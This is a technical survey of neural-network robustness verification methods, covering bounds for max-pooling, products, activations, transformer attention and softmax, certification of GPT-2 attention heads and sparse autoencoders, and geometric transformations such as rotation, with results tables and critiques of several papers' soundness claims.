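A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of several inputs. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) noted that max-pooling had no agreed standard relaxation. If the lower bound of one input is at least the upper bound of every other, the output always equals that input, so it can be represented exactly.

Otherwise, let input i have the highest upper bound ui, and let uj be the second highest. The output is at most the larger of xi and uj, which is a convex function of xi alone. Its chord gives the upper line

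output ≤ uj + (ui − uj)/(ui − li) · (xi − li).

MaxLin, the verifier in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), uses this bound. Any single input can serve as the lower linear bound, since the maximum is never below it.

*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) defines the tightest upper bound for a neuron as the one with the smallest value at the centre of the input box. Different bounds can tie under this criterion. For the maximum of two inputs x1 and x2 in [0, 1], MaxLin's upper bound is the constant 1. Rewriting the maximum as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and using the upper line of the triangle relaxation gives (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2. Both bounds equal 1 at the centre.

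The constant gives the exact upper bound on the maximum itself, and the other bound is looser. But if a later layer subtracts the average of the two inputs, the constant gives an upper bound of 1 on the difference, while the other bound gives the exact value, 0.5.

### McCormick's inequalities for products

Some networks multiply two neurons together, for example in the gates of a recurrent network or in a transformer's attention. Suppose x lies in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy]. The differences x − lx and y − ly are never negative, so their product is not negative either:

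(x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0, which gives xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

The other three pairings work in the same way:

- (ux − x)(uy − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ uy·x + ux·y − ux·uy.
- (x − lx)(uy − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy.
- (ux − x)(y − ly) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly.

These are McCormick's inequalities, which give two lower planes and two upper planes. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues showed in 2019 that each lower plane leaves the smallest possible volume between itself and the product. The same is true of each upper plane. The 2024 method therefore mixes the two planes on each side with a weight between 0 and 1. A weighted average of two sound planes is sound, so gradient ascent can tune the weight.

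For example, suppose a network outputs xy + x, where x lies in [−1, 1] and y is a copy of x. The true minimum is −0.25. The two lower planes for xy are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1, which give lower bounds of −2 and −4 on the output. Putting weight 3/4 on the first plane and 1/4 on the second makes x cancel and gives a bound of −1. Interval arithmetic gives −2.

### What tuning and splitting gain

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on both sides, but a curved function stays nonlinear wherever it is split, and the middle of its interval may be a poor place to split it. Shi and colleagues compute good splitting points in advance for many pairs of interval endpoints l and u and store them in a table. Each point minimizes the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on both sides of the split. Preparing the table took 49 to 112 seconds for a network with sigmoid, tanh, sine or GELU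 activations.

The resulting verifier is called GenBaB. The next table shows how many of 100 test digits each method verified on four networks, two fully connected (six layers of 100 neurons) and two convolutional. The value of ε differs between networks.

| Method | Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | Sigmoid, convolutional | Tanh, 6 × 100 | Tanh, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 30 | 30 | 38 | 16 |
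| CROWN | 53 | 65 | 18 | 55 |
| Tuned lines | 62 | 84 | 65 | 69 |
| Tuned lines and splitting | 71 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
| Not broken by an attack | 93 | 97 | 94 | 98 |

DeepPoly and CROWN give the same bounds for ReLU networks when they use the same slopes, but they bound sigmoid and tanh with different lines. Neither choice of lines is always better. On the fully connected tanh network, DeepPoly verified more than twice as many images as CROWN, and tuning the lines verified more than either.

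Splitting helped more on networks for small colour photographs at ε = 1/255. Shi and colleagues kept only images that CROWN could not verify and an attack could not break. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, the number verified rose from 4 with tuned lines to 60 with splitting. On a GELU network of the same size, it rose from 44 to 82.

Most of the gain on the sine network came from better choices of which neurons to split. Cutting at the midpoint with an older selection rule verified 9 images. A new rule, which uses stored linear bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the output bound, raised this to 56, and the table of cutting points raised it to 60.

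### Sampling plus a safety margin

Deriving bounding lines by hand for every new activation is slow and easy to get wrong. One can instead sample the function and add enough slack to cover the points between samples. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) does this for quadratic approximations of sigmoid and tanh. The slope of sigmoid never exceeds 0.25 and that of tanh never exceeds 1, which limits how far the approximation error can change between two samples.

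The same idea works for lines. For tanh on [−2, 2] with slope 0.42, the largest of 41 samples of tanh(z) − 0.42z, spaced 0.1 apart, is 0.342. The expression changes by at most 0.58 per unit of z, and every point is within 0.05 of a sample, so the true maximum is at most 0.342 + 0.029 = 0.371. Using 0.371 as the line's offset raises the bound on y in the tanh network from 1.52 to 1.58. More samples would shrink the 0.029 margin.

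LinSyn (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) also fits lines to samples, then uses a solver to make sure the lines are sound. Each check applies to only one line, so if gradient ascent changes the slopes, the verifier has to repeat the check for every neuron at every step.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, avoid this with SLiR, a method that tunes only the slope and computes the offset from it. For functions such as sigmoid and tanh, a formula gives the points where the curve has slope m, so computing the exact offset takes only a few evaluations. For tanh, these points satisfy tanh(z) = ±√(1 − m).

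Functions without such a formula need an extra step before tuning starts. SLiR approximates the function by a chain of line segments and shifts each segment until it is certainly above or below the curve. To find a safe shift, it uses a limit L on how fast the function can change. Between two samples, the function cannot rise above the tent formed by a line of slope L from the left sample and one of slope −L from the right. SLiR samples again under the highest peak and repeats until the remaining gap is at most 0.0001 or it reaches an iteration limit. It can then find an offset for any slope by checking only the ends of the segments.

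Every slope gives a sound bound, but some give looser bounds than necessary. If an upper line is steeper than every part of the upper edge of the graph's convex hull, a less steep upper line lies below it almost everywhere. Kern and colleagues therefore restrict slopes to the range found along that edge. Removing this restriction lowered the number of digits verified from 86 to 79 on a network with the LiSHT activation, z·tanh(z).

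The table shows results for convolutional digit classifiers with four activations, each tested on 100 images at ε = 8/255. Swish is z times the sigmoid of z, and Mish is a similar smooth function. The example-guided method, also by Paulsen and Wang, computes templates for the lines in advance.

| Activation | Example-guided | α-CROWN | SLiR | Not broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 70 | 70 | 75 | 92 |
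| Swish | 74 | 47 | 76 | 86 |
| Mish | 28 | 6 | 66 | 92 |
| LiSHT | 11 | 9 | 86 | 95 |

Kern and colleagues report improvements of up to 7.8 times, with the largest on LiSHT against the example-guided method (86 against 11). α-CROWN does poorly on LiSHT because it has no special rule for it and breaks it into simpler operations. Treating z and tanh(z) as separate factors on [−2, 2] gives McCormick lower planes that equal −1.93 at z = 0, although LiSHT is never negative.

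The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On a GELU network for small colour photographs, SLiR verified 21 images, LinSyn 20 and α-CROWN 14. No method verified any images on the LiSHT network. SLiR was slower than α-CROWN on the GELU digit network, taking 5,794 seconds in total against 3,488. For Mish, which α-CROWN breaks into many operations, SLiR was faster, taking 6,213 seconds against 16,172.

### Language models that write abstract transformers

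*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses a language model to write the whole rule. The model receives a description of the operation and the abstract domain and writes code in a small specialised language. A program checks the code for errors, and a second model repairs them. The solver Z3 then tries to prove the rule sound for all values of l and u, not just for one input region. If the proof fails, the solver returns a counterexample.

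One of their cases is HardSigmoid, which is z/6 + 1/2 clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For intervals extending beyond −3 and 3, a model generated the chord as both the upper and the lower line. On [−4, 4] the chord is z/8 + 1/2, which is 0.875 at z = 3, below the function's value of 1, and 0.125 at z = −3, above the function's value of 0. Shifting the chord up by 0.125 for the upper line and down by 0.125 for the lower line would make both lines sound on this interval.

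The system scores how badly a rule violates soundness at sampled points, then returns the best rule so far to the model with its score and the counterexamples. Gu and colleagues prove that the search ends in finitely many steps if every step lowers the score by a fixed amount, but nothing guarantees that the model will find such a step. The score only guides the search, and for piecewise linear functions the solver decides whether a rule is sound. On HardSigmoid, GPT-5 produced a sound rule without needing counterexamples, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more rounds.

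Z3 could not check the rules for GELU, ELU (another smooth activation) and sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked them by hand. Their description of the GELU rule wrongly assumes that GELU is monotonic and takes the output interval from the function's values at l and u. On [−2, 1], this would give [−0.05, 0.84], but GELU falls to −0.17 within that input range. A rule that follows the description is therefore unsound, even though its upper and lower lines are correct. Without a corrected rule, the reported precision of 94% on a small GELU network cannot be treated as the share of images proved.

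*Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2026) avoids checking each candidate by building, for each operation, a family of outputs that are all sound. It then uses gradients to search the family for a precise one, much as α-CROWN searches over slopes.

In an example from Gomber and colleagues, a program replaces x with x − y, given that x ≤ 10, y ≥ 1 and x − y ≤ −1. An existing library uses only the limits on x and y, so it concludes that the new x is at most 9. The third condition shows that it is at most −1. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also sound, so a search can move from 9 to −1 without producing a false bound. Their method reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing solver-based methods, but they tested it on ordinary programs, not neural networks.

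## How well do these methods work on transformers?

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, represent each token in a sequence, such as a word or image patch, by a vector. In each block of a transformer, attention mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The methods described so far apply to the feed-forward network. Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and then normalizes the results.

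An attention layer applies three linear maps to every token's vector, which give a query, a key and a value. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores s1, …, sK in a row into positive weights that add up to 1:

aj = e^sj / (e^s1 + … + e^sK).

The output for token i is the sum of all the values, weighted by row i of a. The block adds this output to the token's original vector (residual addition), and layer normalization rescales the vector before or after this step. Most models run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel.

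### Query-key products

Let a query be (z1, z2), the two hidden inputs of the small network, and let a key be (z1, −z2). Ignoring the constant, the score is z1² − z2² = 4·x1·x2, which lies in [−4, 4].

In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended CROWN's linear bounds to transformers. Their verifier bounds each product in the score using McCormick's inequalities, with a fixed choice between the two available planes on each side. In the example, this gives z1² ≤ 4 and −z2² ≤ 4·z2 + 4. The score is then at most 4·z2 + 8, which reaches 16. The other upper plane for the second product, −4·z2 + 4, also gives a bound of 16. Averaging the two planes lowers the bound to 8.

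*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the planes with a ReLU. The smaller of two upper planes A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B). Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(A − B) gives the linear bound (1 − α)A + αB, so α = 0 gives the plane from 2020 and α = 1 gives its counterpart. GenBaB tunes the same family of weighted planes, but the ReLU form lets a verifier reuse existing rules for choosing α. One version of the method uses the ReLU's input range to select a plane, as DeepPoly does, and the other optimizes α. In the example, selecting one plane leaves the bound at 16, and optimizing α lowers it to 8. Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 robustness tasks on ten sentiment classifiers and report tighter results than the 2020 method on most tasks, with some increase in running time.

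No weighting of the planes gives less than 8, because the remaining error comes from bounding z1² and z2² separately, which misses that their shared term x1² + x2² cancels in the score. The verifier DeepT (Bonaert and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes, which cannot store products of noise symbols and have to enclose them using new symbols. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to polynomial zonotopes, which can store these products, and carries query-key products through exactly. Its method would therefore obtain 4·x1·x2 and the exact range here.

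### Softmax

Suppose a row has three scores, each between 0 and 1.39, so each e^s lies between 1 and 4. A weight is largest when its own score is highest and the others are lowest, and smallest in the opposite case, so every weight lies between 1/9 and 2/3. Suppose also that bounding the rest of the network requires a lower bound on 0·a1 + 1·a2 + 3·a3.

Using the weight intervals separately gives a lower bound of 1/9 + 3/9 = 0.44. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 raises the bound to 0.56, with weights of 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9. But no scores in the box produce these weights, because the first weight is six times the third, while e^s1 is at most four times e^s3.

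Dennis Wei and colleagues derived tighter convex bounds on softmax in 2023. Like CROWN-style verifiers, which use linear bounds, their method bounds the softmax before it applies the coefficients 0, 1 and 3. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) instead computes the exact minimum of the weighted sum over all score vectors in the box.

Their first result is that the minimum lies at a vertex of the box, where every score is at one end of its interval. Write yj for e^sj and cj for the coefficients. The quantity to minimize is

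(c1·y1 + … + cK·yK) / (y1 + … + yK).

If all the y except yi are fixed, the expression has the form (ci·yi + A)/(yi + D), and its derivative has the sign of ci·D − A. That sign does not depend on yi, so moving yi to one end of its interval never increases the value. Repeating this for each score gives a vertex.

There are 2^K vertices, but sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1 to check. Let ρ be the minimum of the expression, which is a weighted average of the coefficients. Giving more weight to a coefficient below ρ lowers the average, and giving more weight to one above ρ raises it. At the minimum, scores with coefficients below ρ are therefore at their upper ends, and scores with coefficients above ρ are at their lower ends. A score whose coefficient equals ρ can be at either end. Since ρ is not known in advance, the verifier tries every cut in the sorted list.

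| Scores at their upper end | y1, y2, y3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| first | 4, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| first two | 4, 4, 1 | 0.78 |
| all | 4, 4, 4 | 1.33 |

The exact minimum is 0.67. Running sums make each candidate after the first fast to evaluate, so sorting dominates the running time, which is proportional to K log K. Negating the coefficients gives the upper bound.

Third, no sound method can give a tighter bound using only the coefficients and the score intervals, because its bound must hold for every score vector in the box, including the one that attains 0.67. A tighter bound needs information about which score vectors the network can produce. For example, the scores in a row share a query and may rise and fall together. If the three scores were always equal, every weight would be 1/3 and the weighted sum would always be 1.33.

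### Values, residual addition and layer normalization

The next step multiplies the attention weights by the values, which also depend on the input. Linear-bound verifiers can apply McCormick's inequalities again. If they use only intervals for the weights, they ignore that the weights add up to 1. If all three values in the example were exactly 1, the output would be 1, but the intervals allow anything from 1/3 to 2.

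Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi replace each value's contribution to the margin with its lower bound and use these bounds as the coefficients c. This is sound because softmax weights are never negative. However, it discards the relation between scores and values, so the bound can combine a low value with a large weight even if the value is low only on inputs where its weight is small. The method also minimizes each row separately, so it may use different worst-case inputs for different rows.

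Linear bounds and zonotopes lose no precision in residual addition, because they represent both terms as functions of the same inputs and opposite parts cancel. Boxes lose this cancellation because of the dependency problem. Vertex-Softmax also loses it, because it returns a number instead of a function of the inputs, and the token's original vector has to be bounded separately. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore also compute the ordinary CROWN bound and keep the tighter of the two for each rival class.

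Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each coordinate. The division is the main reason the output is hard to bound. If a vector has two coordinates, one in [1, 3] and the other in [0, 2], they can be equal, so the lower bound on the standard deviation is 0 and an interval bound on the quotient is infinite. Yet whenever the coordinates differ, normalizing them gives 1 and −1 in some order. Software adds a small constant to the variance, which makes the interval finite but still too wide to be useful. On the two-block language model BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues found that interval bounds after layer normalization were about 10^15 wide.

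They limit this growth with a property of normalized vectors. The d coordinates add up to 0 and their squares add up to at most d, so none can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value. For the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2 model, this limit is 27.7, no matter how loose the earlier bounds were. The limit is a constant, so where it applies, it doesn't reflect how the coordinate varies with the input.

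In their ablation on a transformer with two blocks and eight coordinates per token, polynomial zonotopes without either constraint had an average output width of 4,481 at ε = 0.1. The normalization limit alone reduced this to 8.3. At ε = 0.01, the limit had no effect on the width of 1.10, but requiring the softmax weights to add up to 1 reduced it to 0.70.

### What an exact softmax bound gains

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested their bound on small image transformers with one block and no layer normalization. Some have little more than an attention layer, and others also have a residual connection and a feed-forward network. The next table compares ordinary CROWN bounds with theirs. For the full blocks, theirs is the better of the two bounds for each rival class.

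| Task | ε | CROWN | With exact softmax bound | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% | correctly classified images |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% | correctly classified images |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% | correctly classified images |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% | correctly classified images |
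| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% | correctly classified images |
| Clothing, full block | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% | all images |
| Clothing, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% | all images |
| Grey photographs, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% | all images |

Only the last three rows give certified accuracy. The digit rows leave out misclassified images, so they overstate it. The clothing classifier was right on 70.8% of unmodified images and the photograph classifier on 34.6%, so no verifier could certify higher accuracies for them.

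The largest gains are on the task with only two digits. With ten classes, a certificate has to rule out nine wrong classes, and the exact softmax bound still fails to certify almost 99% of the correctly classified images at ε = 0.03. Most of the remaining looseness must come from the score intervals, the values and the separate treatment of rows, unless the classifiers are not robust. A test on random score boxes is consistent with this. With 4 tokens, the exact bound certified 18.0% of cases, against 12.8% for the convex bounds of Wei and colleagues. With 32 or more tokens, neither certified any.

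The gains over tuned slopes are smaller. On selected small attention blocks, the method matched or beat α-CROWN in most settings but did worse on a block with a residual addition at ε = 0.03. It took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN. In two settings it also certified more cases than branch and bound with a 600-second limit (62.5% vs. 50.0% and 50.0% vs. 29.2%).

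### Attention patterns in GPT-2

The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 blocks and 124 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify what GPT-2's attention heads do, which matters to researchers who explain a model by the tokens its heads attend to. They mainly tried to prove that the token with the largest weight in a given row stays the same over the whole input region. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so they only need to show that the highest score stays above every other score, without relaxing softmax.

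In their main experiments, the region lets every coordinate of the vectors for eight input tokens move by up to ε. By their calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. The certificates therefore cover small numerical disturbances but not the replacement of a word with a synonym.

The table gives the percentage of queries certified, where a query is one row of one head on one input. The attack column is an upper limit on this percentage.

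| Model and block | ε | Queries | Not broken by attack | Polynomial zonotopes | IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 480 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.005 | 480 | 24.6 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 480 | 78.1 | 47.9 | 26.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 96 | 62.5 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 384 | 90.9 | 41.1 | 10.7 | 0.8 |

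The 480 queries come from five inputs and the 96 from one input. GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, took about 2,700 seconds per input.

### Why CROWN fell behind interval bounds

CROWN is usually much tighter than IBP, but here it certified less. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the query-key products. CROWN relaxes each product in a score separately, and its error is proportional to the sum, over those products, of the absolute query weights times the absolute key weights. Their version of IBP first multiplies the query and key matrices together, so positive and negative terms cancel before it takes absolute values. In the example with the score 4·x1·x2, the error is 8 for CROWN and 4 for their IBP. Standard IBP, which bounds each product separately, would also give 8, so the comparison is weak evidence about IBP as most verifiers implement it.

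They argue that this loss outweighs the benefit of CROWN's linear bounds only in wide models. On BERT-tiny, whose vectors have 128 coordinates, CROWN certified 51.2% of queries in the second block at ε = 0.002, while IBP certified 3.8%. Both models use 64 products per score, so the number of products alone cannot explain the reversal. The caption of their main results table gives another reason for GPT-2's second block, which is that CROWN's back-substitution through softmax breaks down when the largest score can change within the region. They provide a derivation only for the explanation based on products.

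### Where sampling replaces proof

Only the certificates for the first block avoid sampling. For later blocks, Zhang and colleagues approximate all the preceding blocks by a single linear function at the original input and add a term for the error. A sound error term requires a bound on how much the gradient can change anywhere in the region, but they measure the change at only 30 sampled points and multiply the largest change by a safety factor. As with sampled Lipschitz constants, the samples can miss the worst point. The method is therefore not sound, although Zhang and colleagues call all their certified results sound.

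The paper also gives a provable error term, which was at least 75 times the sampled estimate on a transformer with four small blocks. It also tests propagating the zonotope through GPT-2's first block one operation at a time, without the linear approximation, but this certified none of the queries in the second block.

The same approach gives the paper's only result about GPT-2's final output. It checks whether the most likely next token stays the most likely of all 50,257 tokens. The check passed for 98% of 50 inputs at ε = 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. It covers all 12 blocks but relies on sampling twice, once for the leading candidates and once for the rest of the vocabulary. With a safety factor of 1.5, the method certified two inputs on which an attack then changed the prediction. Raising the factor to 2 removed these failures, and the attacks found no others, but these tests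 do not prove that the certificates are correct.

The results for another property, that a head's main token keeps at least 20% of the attention, have a more basic problem. In the first block at ε = 0.001, the method certified 95.4% of queries, although the attack left only 89.0% unbroken. At ε = 0.005 the figures are 85.4% and 44.8%. The paper presents this as an advantage and explains that the attack broke queries that the method had certified, but a counterexample to a certified query shows that its certificate is false. Unless the two columns measure different things, at least 40.6% of the queries at ε = 0.005 have false certificates. The top-token rates in the table above never exceed the share of queries that the attack left unbroken.

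The method's clearest use is comparing heads. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first block as detecting repeated words. On 60 prompts at ε = 0.0005, the method certified the top token for one head on every prompt and for the other on 1.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe this difference as invisible without certification. However, the heads already differed on the unmodified prompts, where the first attended to the expected word on all 60 and the second on only 36. A low certified rate also does not prove that the second head's attention changes, because the method is incomplete.

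### Certifying a stand-in for one layer

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies a narrower property on larger models. Sparse autoencoders represent a model's internal vector as a small number of active features, which people can label, and then reconstruct the vector from them. The paper certifies that every coordinate of the reconstruction stays within δ of the original throughout a region. If δ is small, explanations based on the features are more likely to reflect what the model computes.

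The largest case is an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta language model with 16 blocks. The autoencoder keeps the 32 features with the highest values and sets the rest to 0. Interval bounds show which features are always among the 32 and which never are. The other features are undecided, and the number of places left for them is 32 minus the number of features that are always kept. To bound an output coordinate, the verifier adds up the largest possible contributions from undecided features, one for each remaining place.

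For each sentence, the researchers recorded the internal vectors of several paraphrases and used the smallest box containing them as the region, so there is no single ε. The table shows the median results for one early layer.

| Paraphrases | Undecided features | Largest error an attack found | Proved limit δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All earlier content words replaced | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
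| Sentence rewritten by a language model | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The verifier handled all 16 layers for single-synonym changes, but it checked each layer separately, and the errors grew in later layers. The bounds are proven for the autoencoder on each box, not for any attention layer. Because the boxes come from recorded examples, a new paraphrase could fall outside them.

Extending the result to a whole model would require proving that every output of one block lies inside the box assumed for the next. For a GPT-2 autoencoder in the middle of the model, the paper says that the boxes it could verify are about five times too small for this. It also says that bounds carried through attention layers often become too loose to be useful. It proposes retraining blocks so that their outputs are easier to bound.

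## How are rotations, lighting changes and other transformations covered?

The smallest box around a set of paraphrases also contains vectors that no paraphrase produces. The same problem arises for images when a transformation has only a few parameters, such as an angle or a brightness level. A box lets each pixel vary independently, even though a rotation changes all of them together.

### A line segment inside a box

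Adding the same number t, between −0.1 and 0.1, to every pixel of a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit produces a line segment of images, one for each t. The smallest box containing this segment has 2^784 corners, only two of which are on the segment. A verifier that uses the box also has to prove robustness against every change within ±0.1 in which some pixels brighten while others darken.

This already matters in the first layer. Suppose a neuron has a weight of +1 on half of the pixels and −1 on the other half. Shifting every pixel by the same amount does not change the neuron's input, but within the box the input can change by up to 78.4 in either direction.

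Adding an affine layer in front of the network represents the segment exactly. The layer's only input is t, its weights are all 1, and its biases are the pixels of the original image, so it outputs the shifted image. Since t ranges over an interval, which is a one-dimensional box, any method that works on boxes can verify the extended network.

In the small network, let the original input be (0, 0) and shift both coordinates by the same t between −1 and 1. Then z1 = 2t and z2 = 0, so the second neuron contributes nothing. Back-substitution gives y ≤ z1/2 + 1 = t + 1 ≤ 2. This bound is exact and proves that y is at most 2.5. IBP also gets 2 if it first multiplies the old first layer by the new layer, which maps t to (x1, x2). If it goes through the two layers one at a time, it bounds x1 and x2 separately, loses the fact that they are equal, and returns 4.

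### Lighting and colour

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, designed layers of this kind for several changes and called the method Semantify-NN. Their layer for brightness and contrast also clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1. A brightness shift b and a contrast change c turn a pixel x into v = (1 + c)x + b, and clipping turns v into

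ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

For a fixed image, the adjusted pixel value v is linear in the brightness b and contrast c, so the layer that computes v is exact. The verifier still has to relax the new ReLUs that clip v. Every black pixel has v = b, so if b ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, the ReLUs for all black pixels are unstable. Splitting the range of b at 0 makes them all stable.

Hue also fits into a ReLU layer. On a scale h from 0 to 6 around the colour wheel, the red component is full up to 1, falls to 0 at 2, stays there until 4 and is full again from 5. Four ReLUs reproduce this exactly:

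1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

Mohapatra and colleagues measure a certificate by the largest parameter change that the verifier can prove safe. They report certificates two to three orders of magnitude larger than those from the same verifiers applied to boxes of pixels, and a further gain of 100–300% from splitting the parameter's range. The comparison with pixel boxes mostly shows that a box is a poor approximation of the set of transformed images.

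Some transformations need no added layer because they have finitely many results, and the verifier can run the network on each one. This is the case when an image can shift only by whole pixels or a patch can cover only whole pixels. It does not work for rotation because angles vary continuously, and a classifier may be right at 30° and at 30.00009° but wrong somewhere in between. *OccRob* (2023) covers a larger class of occlusions than whole-pixel patches, with a solver-based method that is both sound and complete.

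### Why rotation is harder

Software computes each pixel of a rotated image by rotating the pixel's position back by the angle θ and looking up that point in the original. The point usually falls between pixels, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels that gives closer ones more weight. Each pixel value in the rotated image is therefore a function of θ that involves sines, cosines, absolute values and products.

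For example, suppose that a black image has a white horizontal line, one pixel thick, through its centre. Consider the pixel on this line that is ten places to the right of the centre. Rotation by θ moves its source point 10·|sin θ| rows away from the line, so its value is

max(0, 1 − 10·|sin θ|).

The pixel is white at 0° and black once the image is rotated by about 5.7° or more in either direction. The interval for all angles between −6° and 6° is [0, 1], the full range of pixel values, so it gives no information about the pixel.

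Semantify-NN and FGV, a later tool that Rem Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, bound each operation in the calculation separately. This makes the bounds loose over a wide range of angles, so both tools split the range into many small pieces.

### DeepG's linear bounds on each pixel

DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, bounds the whole function from angle to pixel value at once. It gives each pixel an upper and a lower line in θ. It computes the upper line in three steps, and the lower line in the same way with the directions reversed:

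1. Compute the rotated image at some sample angles. Use a linear program to find the line that stays on or above the samples and is closest to them on average.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the pixel and the line as a function of the angle.
3. Cut the range of angles into pieces and compute the gap at the centre of each. Add the most that the pixel could rise relative to the line within half a piece, and raise the line by the largest result.

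The line from step 1 needs slack to cover the points between samples, as do the sampled bounds on activation functions. In the example, sampling at −6°, −2°, 2° and 6° gives values of 0, 0.65, 0.65 and 0. The best upper line for these samples is the constant 0.65, but the pixel reaches 1 at 0°.

Step 3 adds the slack. The pixel changes by at most 0.175 per degree. With twelve pieces of 1° each, the pixel is furthest above the line at the centres −0.5° and 0.5°, by 0.262. Adding 0.087, the most the pixel can change over half a piece, gives a correction of 0.349, which raises the line to 1.00. With only three pieces, the correction would raise it to 1.35. DeepG avoids such a large correction by repeatedly splitting the piece with the worst bound until it is narrow enough.

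The corrected line is no better than the interval here, because the pixel brightens and darkens symmetrically. Splitting the range at 0° solves this. From 0° to 6°, the pixel lies between 1 − 0.175·θ and 1 − θ/6, with θ in degrees. These lines are at most 0.05 apart, while the interval still has width 1.

DeepG then passes the lines to DeepPoly. Changes in different pixels can cancel during back-substitution because they all depend on the same θ. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG with DeepPoly to prove instead that an adversarial example keeps fooling the network over a range of transformations.

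The linear programs take a long time because DeepG solves them for every pixel. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a formula. The best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise moving it closer would reduce the average gap. For each sample it might touch, the permitted slopes form an interval, and the best slope is at one end. The paper's tool, Super-DeepG, tries every sample for all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor. It also replaces the repeated splitting in step 3 with a fixed grid of pieces.

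Using more than one line on each side also tightens the bounds. In the example, two upper lines, 1 + θ/6 and 1 − θ/6, follow the pixel closely from −6° to 6° without cutting the range at 0°. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) extends DeepG's method to produce such bounds for rotation, translation, scaling and shearing. This method, PWL, needs a mixed-integer solver to verify the network, which limits the size of the networks it can handle.

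### Certified rates

Cohen and colleagues compared these tools on networks from the DeepG paper, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. Without rotation, the digit classifier got 98% of its images right and the classifier of small colour photographs got 74%, so the certified rates cannot exceed these figures. The table shows the results for rotation.

| Images and angles | Method | Width of each piece | Certified | Seconds per image |
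|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, up to 30° either way | FGV (intervals) | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.81 |
| | DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.4 |
| | PWL | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| | Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 |
| | DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.7 |
| | Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |
| Photographs, up to 10° either way | FGV (intervals) | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.4 |
| | DeepG | 1° | 65% | 2,390 |
| | Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 |

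PWL is the most precise method when the pieces are 6° wide, but narrowing the pieces improves precision more than adding lines does. Super-DeepG ran up to 526 times faster than DeepG, but its new formulas account for only part of that speedup, because it ran on a GPU and DeepG ran on a CPU. The PWL figures come from PWL's own paper.

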